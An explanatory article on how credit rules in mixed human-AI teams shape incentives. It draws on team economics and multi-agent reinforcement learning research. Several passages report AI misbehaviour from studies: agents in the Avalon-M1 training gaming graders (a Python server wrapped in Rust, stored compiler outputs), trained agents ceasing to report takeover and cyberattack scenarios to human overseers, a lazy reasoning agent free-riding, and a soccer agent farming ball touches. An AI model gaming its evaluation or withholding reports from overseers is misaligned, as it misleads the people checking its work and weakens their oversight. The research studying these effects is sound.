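# Credit attribution rules in mixed human and AI teams and the incentives they create

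## How a result made together gets divided

A credit rule determines what reward, payment or reputation each member of a group receives for a shared result. Examples include bonus schemes, sales commissions and the author lists on scientific papers. A mixed team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system that produces a shared result. Credit rules are harder to write for mixed teams because their members respond to credit in very different ways, and often nobody can tell who did what.

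Suppose an analyst in a city government has to report on whether the city should switch to electric buses. The analyst knows the depots, the union and the questions the council will ask. An AI system reads several hundred pages of tenders and maintenance records and drafts most of the chapters. The analyst throws out two of the drafts and, in a third, finds a charging cost that the original plan left out. Neither could have written as good a report alone. An engineer at the company that trains the AI has to score its work, because the score will be used in the next round of training, and the analyst's manager has to decide on a raise.

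Team members can't tell from a finished report how to divide the credit for it. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, the computer scientist Christoph Riedl and colleagues describe how an AI that cleans up meeting notes can rearrange the argument so that credit for an idea moves from one participant to another. They call this "contribution dissolution". Disclosure is only a partial remedy, because people cannot disclose an influence they never noticed, and a prompt captures little of a conversation that ran over several days. The group designed a workshop exercise in which participants get a finished report, its earlier drafts and the full log of the team's exchanges with the AI. They then have to work out whose ideas survived, which apparently isn't obvious even from a complete log.

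### Credit as a training signal and credit as pay

Credit changes what both the AI and the analyst do next, but it works differently for each. The AI's credit is a training signal, while the analyst's is pay or reputation.

The training here is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number for how well they went, and shifts toward whatever earned higher numbers. In the standard vocabulary, set out by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that number is the reward, and a policy is a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward.

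Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Through trial and error it learns a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70. No engineer has to program in what the heater is for, because the thermostat learns from the reward alone. The weakness of this method is that if the reward came from a sensor, and the thermostat could warm the sensor without warming the room, it would learn to do that.

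When a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained with rewards, it usually gets one score for a whole response, which makes it hard to tell which part earned the score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem, all about training AI systems and none about mixed teams. An AI agent may take ten to more than a hundred turns on a long task. If the task fails and the training method spreads the final score evenly, a bad step at turn three gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of good steps after it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) extends the point to teams of only AI agents. When all the agents share one final reward, the contribution of any single decision becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the record of the work grows longer.

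Pay doesn't need to be that exact to have an effect, because a person usually knows the rule in advance and adjusts before any credit arrives. An analyst who learns in January that raises depend on the number of reports will probably be writing more and shorter reports by March. The AI doesn't need to know its rule, since in training the reward changes the policy directly. A person can also lose reputation when a shared result goes wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) covers four studies with 1,801 participants, who judged teams that had made a morally serious mistake without it being clear which member was at fault. Participants held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. An analyst who expects this has reason to care how the manager divides blame as well as praise.

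### What moves an AI once it is in use

A deployed AI, one that is no longer being trained, has no use for a bonus. For some years, though, users told each other that promising a chatbot money improved its answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested this on five models that are now old, with offers of a thousand dollars and a trillion dollars. Across 198 PhD-level science questions, the offers made no meaningful overall difference. Performance on individual questions changed by as much as 36 percentage points, but in both directions and unpredictably.

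In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 23 newer models, with eight tasks economists normally use to measure how hard people work. Promising the models pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect, though no model was actually paid. Half of the tasks could hardly have shown an effect, since the models already solved them at least 90% of the time. But accuracy on Sudoku and on counting zeros in a table averaged about a quarter, so there was room to improve if the models could have tried harder.

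The researchers may have been offering the wrong thing. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, addressed this objection by first measuring what each model prefers. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a ranking for each model that predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition whose winner would get a particular outcome funded. Blind AI judges compared the texts written for a high-ranked outcome with those for a low-ranked one.

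| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version | Model-and-task combinations with a reliable gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A high-ranked outcome in place of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An added plea to do well | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |

The second row rules out the explanations that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges could not see a difference. When the competition promised to fund something harmful, however, the models wrote worse than when it promised nothing, and the judges preferred the harmful-cause version only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this looks more like an effect of that training than a preference for some payments over others.

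None of these tests included a human teammate, but there is no obvious reason adding one would make a promised bonus work. A deployed AI's incentives therefore have to come from the habits it learned in training, the instructions it receives, or the company that sells it.

The company's part is easiest to see where the company is paid by results. Intercom sells Fin, an AI that works in a mixed team with human staff, answering customer-service questions and passing some conversations to them. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, clients pay $0.99 for each "outcome". The main kind is a resolution, which Intercom counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore charges full price when a frustrated customer just closes the window, but charges nothing if Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation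 to a person. If a human colleague joins after Fin has answered, and the customer has not asked for further help, Intercom still bills for a resolution. It reverses the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

Intercom changed this rule in March 2026. Darragh Curran, its chief technology officer, explains in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that the old metric counted Fin's work only when no human took part. If Fin gathered the facts of a disputed transaction, took the first steps and passed the case to a person for approval, none of that work counted. Under the new terms, Intercom also charges for a handoff if the client designed the procedure to end in one. It does not charge if Fin hands the customer to a person because Fin could not help or because the customer asked for one.

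Under the old terms, Intercom earned its fee when an annoyed customer gave up, but earned nothing when Fin prepared a case well for a colleague. Intercom, not Fin, receives the fee and decides how to train and instruct Fin. There is no sign that Intercom has tuned Fin to exploit these incentives.

### Free riding, credit grabbing and sabotage

Every credit rule leaves some gap between earning credit and helping the team, and people have been finding those gaps for a long time.

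Free riding is doing less work because you will get the credit anyway. For example, one of four students on a group project might stop coming to meetings because all four will get the same mark.

Credit grabbing is acting to get credit for a result that others would have produced anyway. For example, a salesperson hears that a customer has already decided to buy, then phones the customer and logs the sale.

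Sabotage is making a teammate's work worse, or withholding help, in a way that raises one's own credit. For example, two shop assistants compete for a monthly prize, and one pretends to forget to pass on a message from the other's best client.

The salesperson and the shop assistant know what they are doing, but an AI might not. Training strengthens whatever behavior came before the reward, so a policy that does little while its teammates earn a shared score gets the same reinforcement as one that helped earn it. For an AI, then, the three terms describe behavior and its effect on credit, not motive. An AI can also receive undeserved credit without doing anything to claim it. If a customer finds Fin's answer useless, leaves, and works out the fix alone, the conversation still counts as a resolution.

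### The surplus that belongs to neither

A numerical example makes credit rules easier to compare. Suppose the analyst alone would produce a report worth 50, the AI alone would produce one worth 30, and together they produce one worth 100. The unit could be thousands of dollars saved for the city or points from a panel of readers.

The two solo results add up to 80, so 20 remains:

100 − 50 − 30 = 20

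That surplus of 20 can't be credited to either of them alone, because all of it disappears if either one leaves. The analyst can say that the AI's drafts were worth little until someone who knew the depots corrected them, and the engineer can reply that the corrections were worth little without the drafts. Both are right, and no further fact about the report would settle how to divide the surplus, so reasonable rules can divide it differently.

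The manager pays raises out of a budget, so whatever the analyst gets for the surplus is unavailable to anyone else. A training reward is only a number, so the engineer can score the AI as if it had produced the whole 20 without taking anything from the analyst. The credits in a mixed team therefore need not add up to 100.

Judges divide the same result differently even when they know what each member contributed. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each has a known strength and uses a known fraction of it, so a contestant of strength 5 at 60% effort lifts with a force of 3. Three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation gave credit mostly by force. In earlier studies with the same scenarios, people considered effort, including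 how much more or less each contestant could have tried. When two contestants lifted with equal force, the models credited them about equally, while people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder. The contestants were invented pairs, not mixed human and AI teams, and the models are old. In any case, effort would be hard to use in dividing credit for the bus report, because it is unclear what it would mean for the AI to have tried hard.

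The example also assumes that the 50 and the 30 are known, which is seldom true for a real team. Both are results of work that never took place, so somebody has to estimate them. Zhang's survey of the 69 papers contains a small proof of how wrong such estimates can be, which can be restated in terms of reports. An AI steps in on half of all reports, the half that share some feature no log records, and every report succeeds. Those reports may have been going to fail without the AI, while its stepping in on the rest would have done no harm. Its help then adds half a success per report on average. Alternatively, those reports may have been going to succeed anyway, while its stepping in on the rest would have ruined them. The average effect is then minus one half. The logs are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the logs can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires rerunning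 the work from the same starting point without the AI's step. Engineers can sometimes do that with software agents, but they can't return an analyst who has already read the draft to that starting point.

There are five main positions on how to give credit for a result like the 100. One is to give every member the team's score. Another is to reward closeness to the result and visible activity, such as touching the ball or calling a tool. A third is to reward each member for the difference it makes, as difference rewards and the Shapley value do. The remaining two put the person first, either by rewarding the AI for what its human partner gains or by giving credit only to people and treating the AI as equipment. The positions differ on whether an AI can raise its credit without helping the team and on whether people work less when an AI shares the result, which several experiments have measured.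 Most of the evidence about training comes from teams made only of AI agents, and most of the evidence about workplaces comes from people using an AI they did not train, so there is little evidence on either question from teams like the one behind the bus report.

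## Rewarding everyone for the team's result

A team reward gives every member the whole team's score. For the bus report, the engineer would enter 100 as the AI's training reward, and the manager would base the analyst's raise on the same 100. Neither would have to estimate what the analyst or the AI could have done alone, or decide who deserves the surplus of 20.

A team reward also aligns each member's incentives with the team's result. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of rewards "factored" if any change in one member's behavior raises that member's reward exactly when it raises the team's score. A team reward always meets this condition, because each member's reward is the team's score. Members therefore can't gain from sabotage. If the AI withheld the maintenance figures from the analyst, the report would get worse and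 the AI's own reward would fall. Members don't gain from grabbing credit either, since taking over a chapter that the analyst would have written just as well leaves the score unchanged.

Rules that compare teammates with each other lack this protection. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the economist Bengt Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, explains that comparing workers who face the same conditions helps an employer tell effort from luck. But if those workers also have to work together, the comparison harms cooperation or leads them to collude. The shop assistant who "forgets" to pass on a client's message is responding to such a comparison.

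The same lecture contains a principle that counts against team rewards. Extra evidence improves an incentive contract if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. If the drafts show that the analyst found the missing charging cost, a rule based only on the finished report leaves that evidence out. So the case for team rewards is strongest where evidence about individuals is poor, or where using it would set teammates against each other.

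### Splitting the result between people

The classic objection to team rewards is free riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) analyzes it for teams whose members divide what they produce. "Moral hazard" is economists' term for the problem of paying for effort you can't observe.

Suppose two people together produce output worth e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their efforts. Effort costs each of them e²/2, so each additional bit is more tiring than the last. If they split the output equally, the first person ends up with

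(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2

An extra unit of effort adds 1 to the output but only one half to the pay of the person who makes it. The marginal cost of effort is e₁, so the person stops at e₁ = 1/2, and the partner does the same. Together they would do best if each made an effort of 1, where extra effort costs as much as it produces.

| | Effort of each | Output | Total cost of effort | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
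| Equal split | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Efficient effort | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. If one person gets 90% of the output, that person's effort rises to 0.9, but the partner's drops to 0.1 and the surplus falls to 0.59. Larger teams lose more of the possible surplus. Ten people with equal shares would each put in an effort of 0.1 and produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

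By Holmström's theorem, no rule that divides the whole output based on the output alone can make efficient effort an equilibrium, where no member gains by changing course alone. This includes complicated rules with bonuses and fines. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof, and the example illustrates the idea. Suppose both people are working at effort 1 and one of them cuts back to 0.9. Output falls from 2 to 1.9, and the slacker saves 0.095 in effort. To deter this, the rule has to cut the slacker's pay by at least 0.095. But output is 1.9 whoever slacked, so the rule has to cut both people's pay by at least that much, or 0.19 in total. Output has fallen by only 0.1, so if the two divide everything they produce, at least one of them loses less than 0.095 in pay and gains by slacking.

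Letting some of the money leave the team solves this problem. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. The bonus has to be larger than the 0.5 that full effort costs, and the two bonuses together have to be smaller than the output of 2. With bonuses of 0.8, someone who slacks even slightly loses the whole 0.8, so each person prefers full effort as long as the other also provides it. An outsider keeps the remaining 0.4, and keeps everything if the team misses its target. The members would have trouble running this scheme by themselves, because after a near miss they would rather share an output of 1.9 than give it up. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that divide their output among the partners.

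Under this scheme, the outsider earns 0.4 when the team succeeds and 1.9 when it narrowly fails, so an outsider who runs the firm would gain from a narrow failure. And if each member expects the other to do nothing, each does best by doing nothing too. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that the scheme doesn't generally work when members dislike risk. With such members, though, some rules that pay out the whole output can produce efficient effort. One such rule punishes all but one member when output is low and gives that member what the others lose, so the whole output is still paid out.

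### A reward that nobody has to divide

Training rewards avoid Holmström's problem because an engineer can give every agent the full reward instead of dividing it among them. If two AI agents each receive the full output as their reward, the first one's payoff is e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2, and its best effort is 1. The same is true of the second, so the output is 2 and the rewards add up to 4. This is possible because nobody has to pay the rewards in money.

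Employers can get a similar effect with people. Holmström's 2016 lecture describes an employer who essentially rents the job to a worker, who keeps everything the job produces and pays a fixed fee. An outsider could do the same with a team of two by paying each member the full output and charging each a fee of 1, which would break even at efficient effort. But the members would then bear all the risk, and most employees don't want their income to depend on whether a report turns out well. An AI in training doesn't face that risk, because it pays no fee and has no income to lose.

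The cost term also means something different for an AI, which doesn't get tired. Effort lowers its reward in training only if the engineer subtracts something for long answers or computing time. If the engineer uses a copied reward and sets this deduction equal to the true cost of the effort, the AI will have no reason to do less than the efficient amount.

The theorem applies only when at least two members must be paid out of the output. In a team of one analyst and one AI, the analyst could in principle receive the report's whole value in money while the AI trains on the same number. Cities don't pay analysts this way, and the AI's supplier will charge for its use. Still, replacing a human colleague with an AI doesn't have to shrink anyone's share, and could enlarge it. Border's proof assumes people care only about their pay and their effort, so experiments are needed to measure how much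 real workers slack under a team bonus.

Giving every agent the team's reward doesn't remove free riding from training, because a team score is a noisy measure of what one agent did. Suppose each teammate's performance varies at random, by the same amount and independently of the others'. The number of attempts an agent needs to detect the effect of changing its own behavior then grows in proportion to its number of teammates. An agent with eight teammates needs eight times as many attempts as an agent with one. On average the reward still favors behavior that helps the team, so enough data will overcome the noise, but until then training can easily reinforce idleness.

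Wolpert and Tumer used a puzzle about a bar to measure how much this matters. Every week, 60 simple learning agents separately chose which nights to attend, and a night was enjoyable only if neither too few nor too many of them came. When each agent picked a single night, a night was best with three visitors, so the total was highest when three agents went on each of six nights and the other 42 crowded into the seventh. Agents rewarded with the week's total enjoyment did poorly in every version of the puzzle, although a team reward suits it in principle, since the 42 agents in the crowd share in the success of the other nights. The best alternative was a form of the difference reward, which subtracted from the total what it would have been if the agent had taken an average action instead. The subtraction removes most of the noise from the other 59 agents.

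### Lazy agents

A lazy agent is a trained AI agent that contributes almost nothing while its teammates earn the shared reward. Researchers who trained agents to act together in simulated environments had described the problem by 2018. It can arise without any flaw in the reward. Once one agent can do the job passably, a second agent that is still learning mostly lowers the score when it tries to help, so it learns to do little.

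That early work mostly concerned agents that act at the same time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents among language models that take turns. This surprised them because a useless turn becomes part of what the next agent has to work with, so one might expect it to lower the shared score.

Zhang and colleagues studied ReMA, a system for solving math problems with two AI agents and no people. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and a reasoning agent carries them out. They alternate until they reach an answer, and both are trained on whether it is correct. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had just written. To measure this, the researchers hid one contribution at a time from the model and checked how much its next step changed. Before training, both agents'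 contributions mattered. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell nearly to zero and the planner did almost all the work. The pair's score on 500 math problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 despite the training. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the loss, the formula that converts rewards into changes to the model. ReMA uses a multi-turn version of GRPO, a method that makes several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. To stop long conversations from dominating training, the multi-turn version divides each turn's weight by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long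 one, so, other things equal, training reinforces the move that led to the short conversation three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so their turns were reinforced more strongly.

One step of this explanation looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that short failed conversations also receive a smaller penalty than long ones. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by T enlarges the penalties for short conversations just as it enlarges their rewards. If the formula favors laziness, it does so through successful conversations.

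To fix this, they removed the division by T and added a reward for steps that influence what comes next, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. They also trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help. The table gives average scores on seven math benchmarks for two sizes of the 2024 model Qwen2.5.

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
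| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, trained alone | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents with a shared score (ReMA) | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Two agents with the three changes | 58.43 | 62.49 |

With the original loss, two agents did worse than one. To see which change mattered, Zhang and colleagues retrained the smaller model, leaving out one change at a time, and tested it on four of the benchmarks. The full method averaged 50.0 on these. Restoring the division by T lowered the average to 45.0, leaving out the reward for influence to 43.6, and leaving out the restarts to 47.2.

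The flaw in the loss was a large part of the problem, but correcting it wasn't enough. The reward for influence, a rough kind of individual credit, helped at least as much. That reward is an imperfect measure, because a confident mistake can influence the next step as strongly as a good idea. Still, this pair of small models performed considerably worse when rewarded only for the team's score.

### One score for nine agents

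The main evidence on the other side comes from a much larger system. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained teams of up to nine AI agents, starting from an open model with 120 billion parameters. They trained each team on a single shared score, without estimating what any agent had contributed.

One agent acts as chief executive. It reads the task, hires up to eight specialists, and writes their job descriptions. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the others' complete working records. When the task ends, the training method adds up everything the team earned and compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16. It then applies the result equally to everything the agents wrote. If the team did better than usual, training reinforces the output of an agent that only posted a thumbs-up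 along with that of the agent that solved the problem.

The tasks came from 147 training environments, including software projects, scientific questions and betting markets. Each had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Under a time limit, dividing the work raises a team's score whenever it gets more done before time runs out. If there were no limit, a team that finished quickly would score no higher than one agent that reached the same result slowly.

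Zarov and colleagues added a penalty to the team reward to teach the chief executive to hire. Each attempt had a maximum number of hires, and they subtracted points in proportion to the number of places left unfilled. Their stated aim was "to force the model to learn in an organisational setting". The penalty rewards visible activity, because hiring another specialist reduces it whether or not the specialist is useful. The number of agents hired therefore doesn't show that a team reward encourages teamwork, and the agents' behaviour once hired is better evidence.

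Over 200 steps of training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average covers four settings, including one in which the model works alone, so part of the rise may not come from teamwork. A more informative comparison is between the trained model working alone and the same model allowed eight hires. The team scored higher on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16, but the results varied a lot by type of work.

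| Benchmark | Working alone | Up to eight hires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad-level proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| Financial analysis (FrontierFinance) | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% |

A team of nine also writes far more than one agent, and writing more helps by itself. When Zarov and colleagues had a single agent write as much text as the team, the agent recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage on the benchmarks where the team had been ahead. Eight agents that worked separately, with a ninth run of the model choosing the best answer, scored within a point of the team on average. The team's clearest advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed to write the same amount.

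These results show that a team reward can train a useful team of nine, but not that it works as well as individual credit, because Zarov and colleagues trained no version with individual credit for comparison. They also lacked the computing power for an equally large training run with a single agent.

The agents showed little sign of laziness. Early in training, specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of team attempts, and by the end they did so in nearly 60%. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, the chief executive increasingly hired a lead engineer, who did most of the building while others tested and checked.

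The amount of code is harder to interpret. On long tasks, eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. That could be free riding, but many of these tasks had a fixed goal, such as rebuilding an existing program, which limits how much code is needed. Output grew faster with team size on open-ended tasks, which fits the second explanation, but it's impossible to be sure without measuring what each agent contributed.

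The training also gave reason to doubt that the score measured what was wanted. Zarov and colleagues made 305 corrections across 114 sets of environment code, many of them because agents had found ways to score without doing the task. One team, asked to write a database server in Rust, submitted a Rust program that started a server written in Python. In another task, an agent used an existing C compiler to look up the right outputs and stored them, which scored 1,247 points when the best honest attempt scored 289. Under a team reward, members have no reason to cheat each other, but they all have the same reason to cheat the grader and no reason to object when a teammate does.

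### Cooperation and reporting after training

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether training on a shared score made the model more cooperative in general. In one test, copies of the model played a public goods game, in which each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The group does best if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens. The players' interests therefore differ, unlike in training, where they shared a score.

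On average, players contributed about half of their tokens at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100, the halfway point, and 31% at step 150. By the end, the average was back to about half. From step 150 on, nobody contributed anything in the final round of 71% of the games. In a version with a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

Another test, the stag hunt, gives players a choice between a small certain payoff and a larger one that they get only if enough others also take the risk. The share choosing the risky, cooperative option fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents worried more often that the others wouldn't take the risk, and chose the safe payoff, but they didn't become more selfish.

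A plausible explanation is that under a shared score, helping the team never lowers the helper's own reward. An agent trained that way has no practice in giving something up for the group or in trusting partners whose rewards differ from its own. But Zarov and colleagues had no comparison model trained on individual scores, so the changes could also come from long training with rewards of any kind.

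The results on reporting are more worrying. In three invented scenarios, teams of agents could do something harmful, refuse, or refuse and tell a responsible human. In the takeover scenario, the agents could remove a human committee's control over them. In the whistleblowing scenario, a company wanted engineers to sign a doctored safety report. In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed the team to join an attack that would let them claim credit for work they hadn't done.

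The agents' reporting changed a lot, but they continued to refuse in almost every case. None of 2,400 agents took control from the committee, at least 99% of engineers refused to sign at every stage of training, and no agent joined the attack.

| Scenario | Who reported at step 50 | Who reported at step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover | 100% of teams | At most 7% of teams |
| Whistleblowing | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
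| Cyberattack | 77% of teams | 0% of teams |

The fall in the whistleblowing scenario is not statistically significant. Reporting there dropped below 40% late in training, returned to 68%, and then slipped again. In the other two scenarios, reporting fell early and stayed low. For most of training, the agents still recognized the problem and considered telling someone, but rarely did. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because nothing in training rewarded reports to outsiders, though their experiments can't confirm it.

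If they are right, who counts as part of the team matters a great deal. An AI that shares a score with the analyst has a reason to tell the analyst about a doubtful figure, because fixing it would improve the report. It has no such reason to tell the manager or the council, unless the score also depends on what those people learn. The Avalon-M1 tests can't settle this for mixed teams, because every team member was an AI and the humans in the scenarios were only outside overseers.

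### Copies, frozen helpers and people

A shared score may have worked for Avalon-M1 partly because its nine agents are copies of one model. They have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far. Every update therefore reaches all of them. If the model became lazier in general, all nine agents would slack at once and the score would fall sharply, which training could detect and correct. Avalon-M1 also pools the experience of the whole team, whereas each of the 60 agents in the bar puzzle had to learn from its own noisy results. Zarov and colleagues point to experiments published in 2020 and 2022, in which agents with shared weights learned a combat video game from the team's score alone and did as well as agents trained with methods designed to give individual credit.

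Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because the two agents in ReMA also shared weights and one of them still became lazy. A single model can learn to work hard when instructed to be the planner and to write almost nothing when instructed to be the reasoner. Avalon-M1 had other advantages, such as the time limit and the amount of data. Each training step used 3,200 attempts at first and up to 14,400 later, which averages out a lot of noise. Even so, Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would work for teams of hundreds.

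The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a more cautious route with Kimi, which Zhang describes as the clearest public example of training a model to direct a team of AI agents. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents, and its successor K2.6 up to 300. As Zarov and colleagues describe the K2.5 method, Moonshot trains only the agent in charge and leaves the sub-agents unchanged, because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result and because training all the agents together is unstable. With this method, the team's score is used to train only one agent, and the other agents' behavior doesn't change while it learns. The drawback is that the sub-agents never get better at working in a team.

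A mixed team resembles Kimi more than Avalon-M1, because training changes only the AI. A shared score would teach the AI to work with analysts as they are, but analysts still learn, get bored, and adjust how much they do to what the AI does. If an analyst quietly repairs a weak draft, the AI gets the full 100 for it, and training reinforces the weak draft. More data would help separate the AI's effect from the analyst's, as it apparently did for Avalon-M1, but no city has enough analysts to write 14,400 bus reports for every training step.

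## Rewarding nearness to the result and visible activity

A city that can't produce thousands of bus reports for training could score the AI on something closer to its own actions. A local reward credits one team member for an action it took, or for being near a success when it happened. A soccer player might get credit for the last touch before a goal or for keeping possession, and an AI agent for each tool it calls, such as a search engine, or each sub-task it creates for another agent. A coding assistant might get credit for each line that a programmer accepts. For the bus report, the engineer could count the maintenance records the AI opened and the paragraphs the analyst kept.

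Such counts are easy to collect because software usually logs them, and they are available immediately, while the city may wait years to learn whether the buses saved money. They are also less noisy than a team score, because the number of records the AI opened doesn't fall when the analyst has a bad week.

### How much data a local reward saves

*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) showed the size of this advantage by comparing learners that receive only a team's score with learners that also receive the parts that make up that score. In one of its examples, each traffic light in a city learns when to change. Each light has a local reward, such as the traffic through its own junction, and the team's score is the average of these rewards.

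In the simplest case, each of n lights has two settings, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. A learner that sees only the average gets one of n + 1 possible numbers each day. After m days it has seen one of at most (n + 1)ᵐ possible histories, so it can arrive at no more than that many different plans. But there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of right settings, and any single plan scores well on only a tiny fraction of them. For some patterns, the learner therefore needs at least

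m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

days to get within 0.05 of the best score. With 100,000 lights that is about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. Bagnell and Ng themselves write of something like 100,000 days, which leaves out the logarithm, but the formula gives only a minimum. If each light could see its own reward, it would know its right setting after one day, however many lights there were.

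Real traffic lights have noisier rewards and affect traffic at nearby junctions. Bagnell and Ng proved that a learner with local rewards can still learn from a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of the number of lights, so going from a thousand lights to a million would roughly double the trials. Their proof requires that each light directly affects only a few neighbors, that the learner knows which ones, and that it tries every local situation often enough. In a simulation with up to 400 agents and noisy rewards, the learner that saw local rewards needed far fewer trials than the one that did not.

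The learner in the proof uses all the local rewards to build a model of the whole city and then chooses the plan with the best total, so the proof doesn't show that each agent should receive only its own local reward. Bagnell and Ng also tried the simpler approach of training each agent only on its own reward, using a simulated ring of computers in which one machine's failure makes its neighbors more likely to fail. These agents learned much faster than agents trained on the total, but with no guarantee of finding the best policy for the group, because an agent rewarded only for its own machine gets nothing for protecting the one next to it.

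The proof also assumes that the local rewards average out to the team's score. The bus report doesn't meet this assumption, because 20 of its 100 points exist only because the analyst and the AI worked together. Activity counts are even further from meeting it, since the number of records opened isn't a share of the report's value.

### Adding the two rewards together

Many current systems give each agent both kinds of reward. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained small teams of AI agents, with no people in them, using the formula

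reward for agent i = α × team reward + local reward for agent i

where α sets how much the team reward counts. In one team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it, and each revises its work when the two disagree. The team reward is the share of a set of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is also its program's pass rate, so it more or less repeats the team reward. The tester's local reward is the rate at which a known correct program passes the tests it wrote. If the coder's program passes 80% of the trusted tests and all of the tester's tests are valid, then with α = 1 the coder gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the tester gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

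The tester could earn its full local reward with tests so easy that any program would pass them. Only the team reward gives it a reason to look for the coder's mistakes, so the choice of α matters. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1 without tuning it. In a May 2026 survey on training teams of AI agents, Zhang found that developers had set the weights by hand in every mixed reward the survey included.

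In a further test, Zhao and colleagues reduced the local reward to a check that the agent's output had a valid format, and the team reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table shows the share of puzzles solved by pairs of agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Before training | Success and format only | Detailed rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku (4×4) | 72.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
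| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 16.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Finding a path on a grid | 71.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% |

The detailed rewards added at most four points. Bagnell and Ng's result would suggest roughly such a small gain, since a team of two has little of the noise that makes a shared score hard to learn from. The tasks were also short puzzles that a program can check, and the gain might be larger on a task like the bus report.

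Training agents together mattered far more. On the path-finding task, two agents of a smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained separately solved 11.0% and 14.5% of the puzzles alone and 16% as a pair. Agents trained as a pair solved 96%. An agent's skill at its own part, which a local reward usually measures, was a poor guide to what the pair could do.

Their method also uses the reward to choose between moves. At each turn, an agent produces four candidates, and the work continues from the one that scores highest. Zhao and colleagues justify this with a proof that assumes a higher-scoring move never has a lower chance of final success. That assumption is reasonable when the score is a program's pass rate but false for many measures of activity.

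### Touching the ball

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the standard example, a soccer agent that received a small reward for touching the ball, because possession helps a team score. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

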